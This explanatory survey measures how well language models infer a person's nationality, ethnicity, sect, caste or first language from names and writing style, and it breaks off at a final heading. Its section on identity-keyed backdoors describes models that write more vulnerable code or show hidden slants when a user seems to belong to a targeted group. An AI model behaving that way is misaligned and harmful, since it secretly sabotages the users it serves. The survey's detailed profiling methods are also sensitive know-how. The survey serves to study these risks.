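# How accurately language models infer a user's nationality, ethnicity or affiliation from indirect cues

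## What is being inferred, and how is accuracy measured?

Attribute inference means guessing a personal characteristic of someone from text that does not state it. Computer scientists studied it as author profiling long before chatbots, mostly by training classifiers on labeled text to tell a writer's sex or age. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made it much easier because they need no special training set and can guess a birthplace or income as readily as an age. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) made the first broad measurement of this ability, and later studies have extended it to real chat logs, religion and voting. Measured accuracy depends a good deal on what a study counts as the right answer.

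Take an invented message to a chatbot:

> Can I claim part of my hydro bill if I work from home? I've been at this form for a fortnight and I'm properly fed up.

People in Ontario and several other Canadian provinces call electricity "hydro", so the writer probably lives in Canada, or lived there long enough to pick up the word. "Fortnight" and "properly fed up" are unusual in Canada and suggest the writer learned English in Britain or in a country that follows British usage. The message gives no evidence of religion, party or employer, so a model that names one of them is relying on what is common among people who write like this.

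Citizenship, country of residence, country of birth, first language, ethnicity, religion, party and employer are eight separate targets. Nisha, a hypothetical writer, is a British citizen who lives in Toronto. She was born in Nairobi to an Indian family, and her first language was Gujarati. She is a Jain, belongs to the Liberal Democrats in Britain and keeps the books for a Danish shipping company. In her case, knowing one of these facts isn't enough to infer the next. If a model guesses that she is "Canadian", the guess is scored as correct in a study of residence but wrong in a study of citizenship.

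Studies often merge these targets because several of them coincide for most people. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, refer to nationality in their introduction, but their survey asked donors of ChatGPT histories for their country of residence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares Black, White and Singaporean profiles, which mixes two racial categories with a national one. Staab and colleagues are more careful and treat location and place of birth as separate attributes, as does *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), which introduced SynthPAI, a collection of invented profiles. Distinguishing the targets matters most for emigrants, exiles and minorities. If a model guesses "German" for a Uyghur who has a German passport and lives in Munich, the guess is correct for nationality but wrong for ethnicity.

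### Indirect cues

An indirect cue, such as "hydro", is something in the input that correlates with an identity without stating it. If Nisha wrote "as a British citizen", that would be explicit self-identification. In a well-known example from Staab and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 read a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn" and inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

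Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several kinds of cue. They took a plain question about unexplained weight loss and signaled the same identity in four ways. One version added a memory note giving the user's first name as Tyrone. Another rewrote the question in African American English ("I done had"). A third put an earlier conversation about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric drive before the question. The last added a memory note stating outright that the user was a Black male.

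All three indirect versions can mislead. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) argues for cues based on shared practices instead of names, because *Jean* is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and *Sameer* suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Tonneau and colleagues note that some speakers of African American English are not Black and that many Black Americans do not speak it. A possession such as a Cadillac can also mislead, because people from any group can own one.

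Different kinds of cue are also not interchangeable. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much each cue shifted the models' answers to each prompt, then correlated the shifts. The correlation between names and explicit labels was about 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. These correlations measure how models respond, not how well they guess, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result about names applies to dialect.

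Other studies use smaller details. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write short dialogues in which each of the user's five turns contained one cue, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, and none named the group. Matching dialogues either replaced the cues with neutral filler or stated the identity openly. This design isolates the effect of the cues, but it makes inference easier than in real life because all five cues point to the same group, whereas Nisha's two sentences point to two countries.

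### Counting right and wrong guesses

Suppose a test has 200 people, half of whom live in Canada, and a model sorts them by their messages.

| | Assigned to Canada | Assigned elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live in Canada | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Live elsewhere | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Suppose a model is tested on 100 members of a group and 100 non-members, and it assigns 80 of the members and 10 of the non-members to the group. Recall is the share of members whom the model correctly assigns to the group, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of people assigned to the group who belong to it, 80 of 90, or 89%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the model wrongly assigns to the group, 10 of 100, or 10%. The base rate is the share of everyone tested who belongs to the group, 100 of 200, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right,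 170 of 200, or 85%.

Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.84 in the table. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model with high precision but very low recall still gets a low F1. With more than two groups, a study can average the groups' F1 scores, either weighting each by group size (weighted F1) or counting every group equally (macro F1).

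An average score can hide weak results for one country. Zaman and Garimella report a weighted F1 of 0.86 for inferring country across donors from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. For Pakistan alone, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.53, so the model was nearly always right when it answered "Pakistan" but missed almost half of the Pakistani donors.

A score should also be compared with the result of always guessing the most common group. Indians made up 456 of the 1,057 donors in that study, so a program that always answered "India" would be right for 43% of them and have a weighted F1 of 0.26. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments and reported "lift", the macro F1 minus what one would get by always guessing the most common group. The average lift for telling Americans from everyone else was 0.25. With two groups, always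 guessing the larger one gives a macro F1 between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on how uneven their sizes are. The classifiers therefore scored somewhere between 0.58 and 0.75, which is better than that guess but far from reliable identification.

### Why a balanced test misleads

Researchers prefer groups of equal size because a model then can't score well just by guessing the majority group, but few real groups make up half of a model's users. Recall is calculated from only the top row of the table and the false positive rate from only the second, so neither changes when one row grows, provided the added people resemble those already in it. Precision depends on both rows. If the group is rare, even a small error rate among the many people outside it produces more false positives than true positives. With one Canadian resident per hundred users, the model in the table would have a precision of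 about 7%, and its F1 would fall as well.

The proviso about resemblance is serious because Zaman and Garimella's model only had to distinguish Pakistanis from Brazilians, Indians and Nigerians. The sample had no donors living in Bangladesh or Afghanistan, and none in Britain, where many people of Pakistani descent live. The precision of 0.98 on this sample therefore doesn't show how precise the model would be among all the users of a chatbot.

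Balancing can also make a model look less accurate than it would be in use. Agarwalla and Sayer give the example of a Reddit forum on college basketball where most users may be under 25. Knowing this would make guesses about age more accurate, but it doesn't help in a sample balanced by age. They accept this loss because they want to know whether the language itself reveals the attribute. That is reasonable, but the resulting score measures something narrower than how often a guess would be right in use. Balancing one attribute also doesn't balance the others. A forum with equal numbers of men and women may still be mostly extroverts.

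### Where the true answers come from

All of these scores assume that the right answer is known, and the most direct way to learn it is to ask the user. Zaman and Garimella's donors filled in a survey, which is about the best evidence available, though people who will hand over their whole ChatGPT history for pay are unusual users. Agarwalla and Sayer relied on flair, the short tags that Reddit users attach to their names, but they note that users misrepresent themselves and sometimes share accounts. A country in a flair is also vague, since Nisha might choose any of four.

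Official records avoid some of that, but they hold only the categories that an office chose to collect. A passport register would list Nisha as British and have no entry for Gujarati. Tonneau and colleagues' study uses records about names rather than individual people. The US Social Security Administration's figures give the share of men and women among everyone with a given first name, which yields the probability that any one of them is a man or a woman.

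Labels guessed by annotators are easier to get but less reliable. Staab and colleagues labeled 520 Reddit profiles, rating the certainty and difficulty of each guess. They could see which forum a comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the models could do neither. Even so, they produced only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels (eight attributes per profile), and only 50 of those were for place of birth. The test excluded people who revealed nothing, so a model's accuracy measures how often it matches a careful human reader when a human can infer the answer. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) relied even more on annotators' impressions. Its annotators judged race mainly from selfies and gender partly from first names, left out profiles whose gender was unclear, and ended up with 263 users. A model can score well on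 such labels by making the same assumptions a stranger would.

With synthetic profiles, the correct answers are the attributes the researchers assigned. SynthPAI has 300 invented users, whose comments language models wrote in character, with the explicit clues removed. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and other teams can repeat the test. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) found that these users post less than real Reddit users and write much shorter comments. A deeper problem is that the comments reflect one model's idea of how a Kenyan or a Canadian writes, and the model inferring nationality from them has much the same idea.

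Studies that let a model supply the labels have a similar circularity. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models guessing an author's age, notes that the earlier work it reviews relies on scraped or synthetic text whose labels came from either the users or a model. Its own text comes with the author's age on record, which makes it better evidence, but there is very little evidence of this kind for nationality and ethnicity.

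### Backdoors keyed to identity

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor, or hidden behavior, as one that seems normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. In an identity-keyed backdoor, someone has trained the model to show the hidden behavior only when the user seems to belong to a chosen group. The accuracy of inference matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. When a user runs one on their own machine, its developer has no billing address or network location to consult, so the hidden behavior can depend only on the input. If members of the group do not identify themselves, recall is the share of intended targets whom the behavior would reach, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it would affect by mistake. Those mistakes also make the backdoor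 more likely to be discovered. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that inserts bugs only when it detects markers of American software, and note in a footnote that a trigger that fires too often would be easier to catch in testing.

The nearest documented cases involve identities stated in the prompt. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time by default and 27.2% when its instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and suspects a side effect of political training. The consultancy Booz Allen, in *What's in America's Code?* (2026), found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable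 code when the prompt identified the user as US government, and says the models did not generate backdoors. Luria (2026), whose company Hirundo sells a remedy, reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* that apps from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder were 19% more likely to be hackable when the named customer was an American defense contractor instead of a Chinese one.

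*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test model deliberately built to show a left-leaning slant only if the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Here too, the prompt states the identity. None of these results gives a rate for users like Nisha, whose nationality a model would have to infer from a hydro bill.

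## How much does a name reveal?

American lenders, health insurers and political scientists who study voter turnout often know people's names and addresses but not their race. For years they have guessed race from names, so researchers have been testing names for longer than most other indirect cues. The guesses are good for communities with distinctive names but poor for those that share names with neighboring communities. The best language models guess better than the older tools, but they also have trouble with shared names.

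### Surname and county

The standard tool in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts from the racial makeup of everyone with a given surname and then adjusts for where the person lives. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, tested it on 1.9 million members of a national health plan. BISG has since spread to fair-lending enforcement and to research on health and voting (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026, *ℓBISG*).

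A man named Washington lives in a hypothetical county with 4,000 Black residents and 290,000 others. Just over 87% of people with that surname are Black, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017). This example treats everyone who is not Black as one group to keep the arithmetic short.

1. The surname gives him a 0.87 chance of being Black and a 0.13 chance of not being Black.
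2. The United States has about 40 million Black people and 290 million others, so the county is home to 1 in 10,000 of the Black population and 1 in 1,000 of everyone else.
3. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.87 × 0.0001 = 0.000087 for Black and 0.13 × 0.001 = 0.00013 for not Black.
4. Dividing by the sum of the two products turns them back into probabilities, and 0.000087 / 0.000217 = 0.40 for Black.

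So Mr. Washington has a 40% chance of being Black by this method, and a researcher who puts everyone in their likeliest group would count him as something else. If he lived in a county with 100,000 Black residents and 100,000 others, the same surname would give 98%. With the full set of census categories the rule is the same, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) lays out:

P(race | surname, county) = P(race | surname) × P(county | race) / (sum of that product over all races)

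The multiplication is valid only if surname and county are unrelated within each racial group, but they are often related. In an example from Chasalow and colleagues, Hispanic residents more often have surnames of Mexican origin in one county and of Cuban origin in another.

BISG also needs very good records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers only names that at least 100 people reported, including 156,621 last names. Roughly 90% of the voters in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) had a surname in the Bureau's table. For the rest, BISG relies almost entirely on where they live. Few other countries publish similar data, and a census table doesn't help with groups that the census doesn't count.

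### Asking a language model

Another approach is to train a classifier on the spelling of names whose owners' ethnicity is known. Ethnicolr, a neural network trained on the Florida voter file, reached an average precision of about 75% on American racial categories. NamePrism learned 39 nationality groups from 74 million names in email and social media data. Both tools need labeled names for every population they cover. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reviews them along with others. A language model doesn't need these labels, because the news stories, books and web pages in its training data often mention people's names alongside their ethnicity or religion.

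Dasanaike's January 2026 test gave the model a person's full name and county and a list of possible categories to choose from, with no examples. The names came from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Dasanaike drew equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, 2,500 of each from each state, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The test measures how well a model identifies a person's group when asked, but not whether it changes its answers to suit a name when nobody has asked it to.

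The table gives the Florida results in percent, with accuracy in the first column and recall for each group in the others. The last row comes from an October follow-up, Dasanaike (2026), *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*.

| Method | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 83.8 | 88.4 | 81.7 | 92.3 | 72.8 |
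| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 78.5 | 88.5 | 72.2 | 91.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (open-weight) | 76.2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 92.6 | 62.4 |
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | 74.5 | 90.9 | 59.3 | 90.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 70.5 | 90.6 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (open-weight) | 62.3 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 94.9 | 40.5 |
| BISG, surname and county | 68.2 | 86.8 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 48.5 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 78.0 | 91.5 | 67.0 | 93.1 | 60.4 |

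Gemini beat ordinary BISG by almost 16 points, partly because Gemini had the whole name and BISG had only the surname. Adding first and middle names raised BISG to 78.0%, which removed nearly two thirds of the gap. That matched GPT-4o and beat every open-weight model in the January test. Results in North Carolina were similar, with 83.5% for Gemini, 78.4% for DeepSeek v3.2, 77.9% for GLM-4.7 and 78.4% for BISG with full names. Most of these models were therefore about as accurate on American names as BISG's tables with full names.

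The methods differ most on Black and Asian voters. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so "Williams" or "Johnson" is weak evidence of race, and predictions have to rely mostly on the first name.

False positive rates also differed by group. Gemini wrongly labeled about 0.3% of non-Asian voters in Florida as Asian, compared with about 4% for the equivalent error with Black, 6% with Hispanic and 11% with White. These rates are calculated from the recall and F1 scores in Dasanaike's October paper. An answer of "Asian" was therefore nearly always right in this sample, even though the model missed more than a quarter of Asian voters. An answer of "White" was much less informative because it was also the usual answer for names without a clear sign of another group. Gemini gave it for about six in ten of the Black, Hispanic and Asian voters it got wrong.

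### What the first name and the county add

Dasanaike also tested the models with parts of the input removed, including the location, which BISG requires. In Florida, Gemini was right for 69.7% of voters from the surname alone and 76.0% from the surname and county. With the full name, it was right for 82.8% without the county and 83.8% with it, so the county helped much less. Removing the county lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.3 points and DeepSeek v3.2's by five, while GLM-4.7 did slightly better without it.

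Other personal details added little. With party registration in the prompt, Gemini's accuracy on 300 Florida voters rose from 84.7% to 86.7%, a difference of six people.

A person's location can also be misleading, as Mr. Washington's county was. In North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighborhoods and more than 65% in the richest, which tend to be whiter. In January, Dasanaike found no statistically significant trend of this kind for Gemini. In the October paper, however, Gemini roughly halved the trend in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina but did not reduce it in Florida. Gemini is still more likely to misclassify Black people as White if they live in wealthy areas.

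### Is it memory, and are newer models better?

A model might be recalling individual voters from voter files in its training data rather than judging their names. Dasanaike's October tests make that unlikely. Gemini was right for 81.8% of 400 North Carolinians who first registered in 2025, after its training data ended, and for 84.5% of 400 who had registered by 2010, a gap that could easily be chance. It did at least as well on made-up people as on real ones. Each made-up person had the first name of one voter and the surname of another voter of the same race. On surnames missing from the census list, Gemini was right 86.5% of the time, against 42.9% for BISG.

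The October paper also covers 35 models, each tested on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest in Florida, at 81.2%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 80.2% on the same voters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored slightly below the much older GPT-4o in every state. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4 reached 78.4% in Florida, about the same as BISG with full names. Models of such different ages all level off near 80%, most likely because the names don't contain much more information.

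More reasoning made some models far less accurate. Across the four states, GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning off, but only 33% with reasoning set to high. At the high setting, it labeled 91% of the voters White. Labeling so many voters White would cause fewer errors in the actual voter populations of Florida and North Carolina, which are about 60% White, than it did in this balanced sample.

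A low score can also mean that a model won't answer. When the prompt gave GPT-4o only a name and a location, without a list of categories, its accuracy on 2,000 Florida voters fell from 74.9% to 7.2%. It declined or gave an answer outside the categories for 1,842 of them, so the lower score is very weak evidence of what GPT-4o can infer.

### Sects in Lebanon, castes in India

Racial categories in the United States are only one case, and a fairly crude one. Lebanon's voter file records each person's religious sect, and Dasanaike took 500 voters from each of seven sects. Gemini placed 64.3% of them correctly in the January test, against 14% for blind guessing among the seven. The average hides an enormous range:

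| Sect | Gemini 3 Flash, % correct |
|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4 |
| Shia | 86.4 |
| Maronite | 77.0 |
| Sunni | 76.8 |
| Druze | 55.2 |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2 |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2 |

Armenian names are unlike any others in the country. Shia names often include Hussein or Ali, and Maronite names often have a French form. The model did worst on two Christian sects whose names overlap with each other's and with those of other Christians, and it did worse than chance for Roman Catholics.

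Dasanaike's October paper calls that last group Greek Catholic, or Melkite, and reports that Gemini's accuracy was 34.2% on it and 66.5% overall. It is hard to say how much the new label helped, because GPT-4o's accuracy on the same sect fell from 10.2% to 6.0%. A version of BISG that Dasanaike built from the voter file gives a better reason to think that the names limit accuracy. It used the actual frequency of each name in each sect, leaving out the person whose sect it was predicting. With the same regional information as Gemini, it got about 63% right, which was no better than Gemini. But open-weight models had room to improve. In January, DeepSeek v3.2 got 44.5% right overall and recognized only 5.6% of Druze voters.

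India reserves some parliamentary seats for Scheduled Castes (Dalit communities, which have historically suffered severe discrimination) and others for Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities). Gemini assigned 129 of the 130 members who won these seats in 2024 to the correct group. I would give this result less weight than the Lebanese figures, although it is the most impressive in the January paper.

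Members of parliament are public figures, and which seats belong to which group is public record, so the model could have recalled the answers. There were also only two options, and always answering "Scheduled Caste" would have been right for 64% of the members. DeepSeek v3.2 was right for 65.4%.

Caste is harder to infer for ordinary people. India's quota system has four categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and a general category for everyone else. Dasanaike tested 300 landowners from the state of Bihar and 300 elected village heads from Rajasthan, with 75 people in each category. Gemini was right for 74.0% in Bihar and 57.0% in Rajasthan. Many people in Bihar have a surname that is also the name of a caste, such as Paswan, Chamar or Dusadh, and the model correctly classified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where names have fewer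 consistent markers of caste, it correctly classified 48.0% of the Scheduled Caste village heads. It was more accurate for Scheduled Tribes in Rajasthan (72.0%) than in Bihar (58.7%).

A model can estimate a group's share of the population accurately even when many of its individual guesses are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. Dasanaike compared population shares inferred from samples of voters' names in six countries with census figures. Gemini estimated that Muslims made up 13.9% of India's voters, close to the 14.2% in the census. In other countries, its errors favored large groups. It classified 24.7% of Ugandan voters as Baganda, who make up 16.5% of the population. In Costa Rica, it classified 0.2% of voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census, because many Indigenous people there have Spanish names.

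### Ninety-nine nationalities

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested nationality more directly. It used name2nat, a public dataset of names in Latin letters, with 500 to 800 people for each of 99 nationalities. Inoshita gave GPT-4.1-mini 7,534 of these names under six prompts and trained six conventional classifiers on most of the others. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

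| | 99 nationalities | 14 regions | 6 continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain prompt | 75.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, best prompt | 77.6 | 75.1 | 85.4 |
| Best trained classifier | 48.1 | 69.0 | 78.0 |

The model guessed nationality best when prompted to criticize its first answer and correct it if necessary. With the plain prompt, its top five guesses included the right nationality 87.7% of the time.

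GPT-4.1-mini correctly classified only 70.5% of Dasanaike's Florida voters, even though it had four groups to choose from instead of 99. The number of options evidently matters less than how different the names are. Finnish and Georgian surnames look very different, while Black and White Americans have shared surnames for centuries. Memorization may also have raised accuracy in Inoshita's test, because name2nat has been public since 2020 and Inoshita did not check whether the model had seen its names and labels in training.

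The table's middle column shows that the model did worse on 14 regions than on 99 nationalities, which is odd because anyone who knows a person's country also knows the region. The way the regions are drawn is a likelier cause than the ceiling effect Inoshita proposes, since a ceiling would stop a score from rising but wouldn't make it fall. Inoshita's Northern Europe contains one nationality and Western Europe eleven, so a model that placed a Swede in Northern Europe may well have been marked wrong. When Inoshita took the region from the nationality the model had named, the region was right for 86.2% of names.

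Accuracy fell from 79.4% for the third of nationalities with the most names in the dataset to 72.5% for the third with the fewest. The true drop is probably larger, because Inoshita left out 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names each, and models have likely had the least chance to learn these.

When the language model in Inoshita's study guessed the wrong nationality, it still picked the right region 43% of the time (788 of 1,831 wrong guesses). It made far fewer mistakes than XLM-RoBERTa, one of the trained classifiers, but its mistakes were hardly any closer, since 41% of XLM-RoBERTa's were also in the right region. Inoshita also argues that the language model's errors are near misses, and writes that it found the right region in 86.2% of cases even when the nationality was wrong, but that figure includes all the names whose nationality it got right.

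Some of the errors are barely mistakes. The three most common were labeling English people British, Tamils Indian and Welsh people British, which reflect how the dataset defines nationality more than how well the model performs. Other errors matter a good deal. The model labeled Belarusians Russian, Taiwanese people Chinese, and Uruguayans and Paraguayans Argentine, each time choosing the bigger neighbor. Labeling someone from Taiwan "Chinese" counts as getting the region right, but it is useless to anyone who wants to tell the two apart.

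### What a name cannot settle

When people from different groups share a name, even a better model can't tell them apart by name alone. If 60% of the people with a name belong to one group, the best possible guess from that name is wrong for the other 40%. A language model included Lee in a list of Asian surnames it generated for Chasalow and colleagues, who point out that most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. Inoshita's data includes a Guatemalan man named José Manuel Hernández. GPT-4.1-mini guessed that he was Mexican and XLM-RoBERTa guessed that he was Dominican, and nothing in the name distinguishes these nationalities.

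Because of migration, a person's name may not match their nationality. Santokh Singh Matharu is Kenyan in the same dataset, but the model answered Indian. It would probably also answer Indian for Nisha, the British bookkeeper in Toronto, if she had a typical Gujarati name. That would be right only about her family's origins. Marriage can make even those origins harder to infer. If she married a Dane and became Nisha Sørensen, only her first name would still suggest a link to India.

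Writing a name in Latin letters can remove evidence of its origin or add it. The Chinese surnames 王 and 汪 both become Wang in the standard romanization. But 李 is usually Li in mainland China and Lee in Hong Kong, so the spelling can suggest where a family comes from. Inoshita tested only romanized names and expects the original scripts to give stronger clues.

A larger problem in applying these results to chatbots is that both researchers gave the model a name and told it whose it was. Someone who asks a model on their own computer about a tax form may never give a name, and any names they mention may belong to a client, a colleague or a character in a story. Many people sign messages with only a first name, and Dasanaike did not test first names alone. Without a name, the model has to rely on how the person writes and what they mention.

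## Can a model tell a writer's first language from their English?

The way people write English can reveal their first language, even if they never give a name. Inferring a writer's first language this way is called native language identification. Language models do it well when given a page of a learner's unedited writing and a short list of possible languages. They do much worse on short or heavily edited text, and knowing a writer's first language is often not enough to infer their nationality.

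### How one language shows through another

People who learn a second language carry over habits from their first. Zhang and Salle (2023), in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 guess the first language of people who took an English exam and explain its guesses. Some of the phrases it picked out are easy to trace:

- A Spanish speaker wrote "related with reality". Spanish uses *con*, the usual word for "with", where English has "related to".
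- A Chinese speaker wrote "could serve as path for people". Chinese has no articles, so learners often leave out "a" and "the".
- An Italian speaker wrote "Is important understand". That is *È importante capire* word for word, and Italian needs no subject such as "it".

Linguists call a word-for-word translation like the Italian one a calque. A writer's first language also affects their vocabulary and spelling. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, give the example of "sensible" in place of "sensitive", which an Italian might write because the Italian for "sensitive" is *sensibile*.

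One such phrase is weak evidence because a missing "a" fits several languages, including Russian and Korean, which also have no articles. So a model has to combine many small signs across a whole text.

GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to how it identifies a writer's first language. In one case, it attributed the phrase "my fist job" to Spanish word order, in which adjectives follow nouns. But its own translation, *mi primer trabajo*, puts the adjective first, as English does, and "fist" is probably a typo.

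### Exam essays

Most of the research uses TOEFL11, a collection of essays from an English exam for university applicants. The writers' first languages are Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. All eleven groups answered the same eight questions, so an essay's topic is little help in identifying the writer's first language. The test set has 100 essays per language, averaging 348 words.

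GPT-4 correctly identified the writer's first language from a list of eleven for 91.7% of essays, with no training on the task. Random guessing would get 9.1%. The best result before 2023 was 89.0%, from a separate copy of the small model GPT-2 trained for each language. GPT-4 most often confused Hindi with Telugu, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean with one another. When Zhang and Salle did not give GPT-4 the list of languages, its accuracy fell to 86.7%. It named a language outside the eleven for 22 of the 1,100 essays, so most of the extra errors were mix-ups among the eleven.

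Open-weight models were far behind at first. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) tested five small ones, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training on essays labelled with the writer's first language). It also used ICLE-NLI, a set of longer essays by highly proficient learners from seven first-language backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

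| Model | TOEFL11, as released | TOEFL11, fine-tuned | ICLE-NLI, as released | ICLE-NLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 90.3 | 28.2 | 96.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6 | 89.8 | 53.1 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.8 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.2 | 78.7 | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 18.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | – | 95.5 | – |

As released, the open models' accuracy ranged from 13.6% to 75.8% across the two collections. Some barely distinguished between the languages. Gemma mostly answered French, and Llama 2 mostly answered Chinese. After fine-tuning, Gemma nearly matched GPT-4 on one collection and beat it on the other. Size also mattered. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B got 84.0% on TOEFL11 without fine-tuning in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Nicholls and Alperin, 2025).

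### Had the models already seen the essays?

OpenAI does not publish its training data, and Ng and Markov worried that GPT-4 had trained on the test essays. They also suspected that Llama 3 had trained on ICLE-NLI, because it scored so well before fine-tuning and gained only 2.7 points from it. Zhang and Salle thought GPT-4 was unlikely to have trained on TOEFL11 because, as far as they knew, the essays were not public.

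The best evidence for the suspicion comes from *Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues, 2025). Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 got 83% on TOEFL11 but only 39% on FCE, a collection of scripts from another English exam. FCE is harder because it has 16 first languages, including close pairs such as Spanish and Catalan, and the test used only about 124 scripts. But GPT-4 got 83% on FCE after fine-tuning, so the scripts contained enough evidence to identify most of the writers' languages. GPT-4 without fine-tuning also did poorly on learners' Italian (31%), Portuguese (45%) and Norwegian (52%).

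Results on newer essays suggest that models can do well without having seen the test essays in training. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on essays from Write & Improve, an online practice service for learners. The essays were not public when Meta released the model. It identified the writer's first language with 92.0% accuracy across nine languages, even with names and non-English words masked. On TOEFL11 essays from the same nine languages, it reached 96.0%. This improves on GPT-4's 91.7% by less than it seems, because the nine exclude Korean and Telugu, which models tend to confuse with Japanese and Hindi. The best earlier result on these nine was 95.1%.

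Uluslu and colleagues got these scores without asking the model for an answer. They put a line before the essay that named a candidate language, for example "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text". Then they measured how probable the model found each successive word of the essay, repeated this for every candidate, and chose the language that made the essay most probable:

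score(language) = sum over all words of log P(word | language, earlier words)

(Strictly, the sum is over tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.) With full texts, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was about twice as accurate by this method as when asked directly. So a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that an open-weight model lacks the information.

### Grammar or subject matter?

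A model could also correctly identify a writer's first language from what they write about. For example, a mention of "my Abitur", the German school-leaving exam, is a strong clue that the writer's first language is German, regardless of their grammar.

A 2025 study by Uluslu and colleagues tested whether models could identify a writer's first language from 440 TOEFL11 essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 96.5 out of 100 on the original essays. The researchers then added a false signature to each essay, such as a Spanish name and a Madrid address under an Italian's essay, and told the model to ignore names and cultural references. Its F1 fell to 24.6, about what blind guessing would give. Adding a false remark about espresso or siestas lowered F1 nearly as much, to 31.0.

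So models rely on a name or a stereotype when the text contains one, even if the grammar contradicts it. Their high scores on ordinary essays may not come from such clues, though. Masking the names in the original essays made almost no difference, with an F1 of 96.4, but masking can't remove clues such as an opinion or a custom.

The researchers also built a version that relied on language errors alone. Three prompts had the model list the errors in grammar, vocabulary and idiom, and a fourth had it guess the first language from those lists. Its F1 was 73.7 on the TOEFL11 essays and 62.2 on Write & Improve, and the false clues hardly affected it. These figures probably understate how much the language itself reveals, because a list of errors leaves out a writer's correct but characteristic habits, such as favoring certain sentence structures.

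### Reddit comments, research papers and short messages

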